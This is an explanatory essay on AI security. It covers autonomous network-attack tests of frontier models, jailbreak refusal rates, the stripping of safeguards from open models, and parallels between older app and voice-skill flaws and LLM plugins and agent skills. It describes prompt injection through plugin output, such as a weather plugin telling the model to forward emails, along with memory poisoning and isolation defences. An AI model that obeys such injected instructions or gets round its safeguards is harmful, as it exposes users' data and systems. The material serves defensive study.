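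The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests whether models can attack a whole network. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

It then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours,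 and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

Even with those caveats, the weakness of Malla's exploits is no longer very reassuring. In 2023, a customer who got past a commercial model's refusals gained a tool that couldn't exploit a published flaw. That customer would gain far more today, so much more depends on refusals and the provider's monitoring. Refusals have improved. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it still failed to refuse about one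 request in twelve, and a real attacker can keep trying.

### Whether to restrict open models

Malla calls for limits on access to uncensored models. In the later study, Lin, Li and colleagues go further and want companies that rent out computing power or training tools to check the data their customers train on. They also want Hugging Face to look for uncensored models itself instead of waiting for users to report them. The site had flagged only 16.5 per cent of the uncensored models the researchers found.

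Their own data show that most people who build on uncensored models are not criminals. Of 229 open-source applications on GitHub that used such models, the researchers classed only 14 as malicious, all for erotic role-play or storytelling. Many of the others were private chatbots, document tools or voice assistants. Models with safeguards also tend to refuse legitimate questions about medicine or computer security, so doctors and security testers have a reason to want models without safeguards.

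Restrictions may also come too late. A third of the uncensored models had already spread to five other hosting sites, so they would still be available if Hugging Face removed them. Releasing an open model with safeguards is not enough either, because others can cheaply remove the safeguards. In the researchers' tests, models altered in one such way answered 68 per cent of harmful requests, up from 13 per cent. In 2023, a ban on open models would have affected only two of the 198 Malla projects.

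The 2023 figures, however, describe a time when commercial models were easy to jailbreak and open ones were weak. As providers get better at refusing, criminals have more reason to switch to models that no provider controls, and those models are improving. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that GLM-5.3, from a Chinese series known for open releases, came close to the model that had set the record in April, and that its safeguards were easy to bypass. Anthropic sells competing closed models and so has an interest in this finding, but the risk is real, because a model's maker can't switch off a downloaded copy of that strength if someone misuses it.

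The objections are strongest against a general ban, which would burden many legitimate users and couldn't recall the copies already circulating. They are weaker against hosting sites checking newly uploaded models, especially those whose makers advertise them for crime. These checks would make dangerous models harder to find, but they wouldn't stop a skilled criminal from removing a model's safeguards privately. Two of the smaller sites, OpenCSG and WiseModel, told the researchers they would use the findings to improve their services.

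## Earlier studies of web, mobile and voice-assistant apps, and what they suggest about plugins

Wang had spent years studying products whose parts come from different companies, such as web shops that use PayPal for payment, before HouYi and Malla, neither of which measured the security of plugins. Some of the flaws he and his co-authors found in those products resemble those researchers now report in plugins and other add-ons for LLMs.

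### Software that trusted messages without checking them

A web shop that takes payment through PayPal or Amazon relies on messages to confirm that a shopper has paid, and many of these messages pass through the shopper's browser. In *How to Shop for Free Online* (2011), Wang, Chen and colleagues examined whether a dishonest shopper could exploit this. (The first author is Rui Wang, then also at Indiana.) They studied the code of two popular shop programs, NopCommerce and Interspire, and tested the retailers Buy.com and JR.com from the outside.

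NopCommerce sent the order number and price to PayPal through the browser, where the shopper could change the price. After the payment, NopCommerce checked that the order existed and was still unpaid, but not how much the shopper had paid. In a test shop, the researchers paid $1.76 for an item costing $17.76, but the invoice showed the full price.

Signed messages could be misleading too. An attacker could open a seller account with Amazon, pay himself, and have Amazon send the signed confirmation to someone else's shop. The signature was genuine, but the shop never checked who had received the money.

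The researchers also placed at least eight orders with real shops, on a lawyer's advice, and no shop lost money. Buy.com sent them an alcohol tester and a charger for free because it accepted proof of an earlier payment as proof of a new one. Only one shop noticed a problem with a payment. The vendors fixed all the flaws, and Amazon released corrected code 15 days after hearing of an error in its software kit.

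For the longer term, the researchers recommended automatic verification, in which a program searches for any sequence of steps that lets a shopper avoid paying. Their tool found every flaw they had found by hand in Interspire, plus a simpler version of one attack. But it ran out of memory when they tried to rule out attacks of up to six steps across all four payment methods. They therefore advised developers to keep the payment methods separate so that a tool could check each one on its own. *How to Shop for Free Online* won the Best Practical Paper award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

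Four years later, Wang and other researchers found a similar failure between apps on the same device. Apple runs most apps from its stores in a sandbox, which stops an app from opening other apps' files. Apps still need to share some things, and *Unauthorized Cross-App Resource Access on MAC OS X and iOS* (Xing, Bai and colleagues, 2015) examines how they share them.

One shared service was the keychain, where Mac apps store passwords. A malicious app could create an entry under the name another app was going to use and list that app as an authorised user. The other app would then save its password in that entry, where the malicious app could read it. If the entry already existed, the malicious app could delete it and put a copy in its place. On iPhones, a malicious app could claim the link address that Pinterest used and receive the Facebook login token meant for Pinterest.

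The researchers collected 1,612 free Mac apps and 200 iPhone apps and wrote a scanner to look for missing checks. At least 88.6 per cent of the scanned apps that used these channels were vulnerable. They also examined by hand 20 of the apps that used the keychain and could exploit 18.

Xing and colleagues wanted Apple to decide what the operating system could check for each channel, tell developers what else to check, and give them the means to do it. They also wanted Apple's stores to test for missing checks before approving an app. Months after the first report, Apple's only change to the keychain was to replace one predictable account name with a random number, which didn't help because an attacker could read the new name. Meanwhile, the researchers built a program that warned Mac users of most of these attacks.

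### What app stores failed to catch

Apple's reviewers approved every attack app in that study, and the researchers withdrew the apps at once. A store with a million apps also needs a check that is fast and uses few resources. In *Finding Unknown Malice in 10 Seconds* (2015), Chen and colleagues proposed MassVet, a check of this kind for Android. It relies on the fact that criminals seldom write an app from scratch. They usually take a legitimate app, add a malicious component and upload the result, often reusing the component in other apps.

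MassVet therefore compares each new app with those already in the store. If two apps have nearly the same screens, it checks the code that differs. If two apps seem unrelated, it checks the code they share, leaving out common libraries. It doesn't need a prior description of the malware. The researchers ran it on nearly 1.2 million apps from 33 stores. It took less than ten seconds per app and found over 100,000 malicious ones, more than any of the 54 scanners on VirusTotal. A criminal who wrote new code for every app would probably evade it.

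Vetting is harder still on smart speakers. Amazon and Google let other companies add functions, which Amazon calls skills. A user starts a skill by saying its name, without installing anything. The skill runs on its developer's server, so the developer can change it after the store approves it. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, described two attacks that exploit this arrangement. They published the study in 2019 as *Dangerous Skills*.

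In voice squatting, a malicious skill takes a name that sounds like another skill's name or contains it. Alexa picked the skill whose name matched the most words, so "open Capital One please" would start a skill called "Capital One Please" if someone had registered one. In voice masquerading, a skill that is already running pretends to hand over to another skill, or says goodbye and keeps listening.

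To test whether people would fall for squatting, the researchers published four harmless skills with names similar to that of a popular skill, "sleep sounds", and, for comparison, a fifth with an unrelated name. In three weeks, 325 people opened one of the four, "sleep sounds please", and 200 opened the fifth. Users also tried 52 times to switch to another skill and 485 times to stop the one they were using. A masquerading skill could have exploited all of these attempts.

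The researchers then checked 19,670 Alexa skills and found 4,718 whose names matched or sounded like another skill's. That number overstates the danger, because Amazon allowed duplicate names and 66 skills were called "cat facts". Excluding identical spellings leaves 2,630, or 13 per cent of the skills checked. It is hard to see an innocent reason for naming a skill "me a dog fact", but few of these skills were necessarily attacks.

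Zhang and colleagues proposed that stores scan for confusing names. They also built a detector for masquerading, which flags when a skill imitates the assistant or when a user seems to be talking to the assistant rather than the skill. When it flagged real users' remarks as meant for the assistant, it was right 95.6 per cent of the time. Amazon and Google acknowledged the problems.

### Who has compared apps with LLM plugins

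The four papers predate LLM applications, and Wang does not appear to have connected them with plugins since. Malla comes closest to doing so. It recommends that hosting platforms enforce rules, as mobile app stores try to, but it is concerned with criminal products rather than flaws in legitimate ones. Treating his earlier work as a warning about plugins is therefore an inference.

Yuhao Wu, Umar Iqbal and colleagues, who designed a system called IsolateGPT, wrote that LLM apps resemble apps on earlier computing platforms, which were also too poorly isolated from each other.

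### What researchers have found in plugins and agent skills

ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI launched in 2023 and withdrew in 2024, had some of the same problems. Iqbal, Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner catalogued ways plugins, users and the platform could attack one another, and found real plugins that showed the potential for such attacks. In 2024, the security company Salt Security reported that a service for building plugins didn't properly check which user a request came from. An attacker could impersonate another user and, through one plugin, reach that person's private code on GitHub without having to manipulate the model. The flaw resembled that of the web shop that never checked whose payment Amazon had confirmed.

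AI agents now use skills too, but these share little with Amazon's beyond the name. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, that helps an agent do a particular task. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) warns that skills run with all the privileges of the agent that loads them. A skill for formatting documents can therefore access anything the agent can.

Two large studies give very different impressions of the risk. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1 per cent and strong signs of malicious intent in 5.2 per cent. A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, checked how skills behaved and confirmed 157 malicious ones among 98,380, or 0.16 per cent.

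The samples and methods differ, but the gap suggests that many suspicious-looking skills are just badly written. The lower figure is better evidence of how common attacks are, though it excludes any skill that behaved well during the test. HouYi's first three authors were on both teams, but Wang was on neither.

The confirmed attacks also look like those on earlier platforms. One actor made 54.1 per cent of the malicious skills from templates that imitated known brands, much as a squatting voice skill uses a bank's name. Disclosure worked better than it had for Malla, where most of the reported projects stayed online. Within 30 days of the report, 93.6 per cent of the malicious skills were gone.

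Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, trace the worst threats to the way skills work in general. Marketplaces don't have to review skills, and users who approve a skill once go on trusting it. Wang's earlier studies dealt with similar problems. On smart speakers, for example, a developer could change a skill after approval. The fact-of-the-day plugin that stole WhatsApp messages in 2025 also changed its description after approval. Li, Wu and colleagues also blame the lack of a boundary between data and instructions, which has no close equivalent in the older systems.

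### Where the comparison fails

A sandbox is ordinary code that applies a rule. When a Mac app tries to open another app's folder, the system checks the app's signature and blocks access if the app isn't on the list of allowed apps. Xing and colleagues found flaws that let apps get around this check, but Apple could repair them.

A model reads instructions and data as one text and has no such check. A malicious weather plugin can therefore misuse the email plugin without breaking into it. It can return a forecast with an added instruction to forward the latest emails, and a model with access to both plugins may follow that instruction.

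This makes some older remedies less useful. Better authentication would have stopped many of the attacks on web shops and Mac apps, but it only establishes who sent a message. A legitimate search plugin can prove its identity and still return a web page containing a stranger's instructions.

Comparing uploads, as MassVet did, is also less reliable when the harmful part is a sentence, because an attacker can reword a sentence more easily than a program. It could still catch attackers who reuse text, such as the one who used templates to make over half of the malicious skills. Checks for imitated names should work for plugins with little change, since a marketplace can reject a name that copies a brand without predicting what any model will do.

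### Isolation around the model

Developers can still separate apps from one another, even though the model itself has no internal boundaries. IsolateGPT gives each third-party app its own model. A central component passes requests between apps in a fixed format and asks the user for permission. The malicious weather plugin would then be connected to a model that has no access to the emails. In its designers' tests, IsolateGPT stopped many attacks that work on systems without isolation, and the apps kept their functions. For three quarters of the requests, isolation added less than 30 per cent to the running time.

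Other work also supports this approach. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends giving each tool only the access the user's current task requires and separating sensitive tools from the rest. According to *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), prompt injection, tool misuse and poisoned memory often have the same structural cause. The test of Progent, which applies rules to an agent's actions from outside the model, also supports such limits.

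But isolation can't protect an app from text it has to read. An email assistant with its own model may still follow an instruction in an email and misuse the mailbox it manages. Strict isolation also makes products less useful. In the 2015 study, iPhones were safer than Macs largely because their apps could share less. But people want agents because they can carry information from one tool to another. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed protections cut an agent off from the feedback it needs to adapt. Their system, VIGIL, instead checks the agent's planned actions before allowing them.

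Wang took a similar view in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper he co-authored. The paper argues that fixed access rules suit predictable software but can't manage the way information moves between agents, and it calls for controls that go beyond a simple yes or no. Such controls would make agents more flexible, but a control that has to judge context probably needs its own model, which an attacker could try to fool.

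An agent's memory can also carry an attack across sessions, because an agent may save a poisoned note today and act on it next week. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that both steps look normal and that no single session contains evidence of both.

*MemPoison* (2026) lists Wang last among the ten authors on A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence that compares related memories and treats disagreement between them as a warning. The survey reports that A-MemGuard stops more than 95 per cent of attacks and reduces the system's throughput by about 15 per cent. Other defences did much worse once attackers adapted to them, so A-MemGuard may well stop fewer attacks by people who know how it works.
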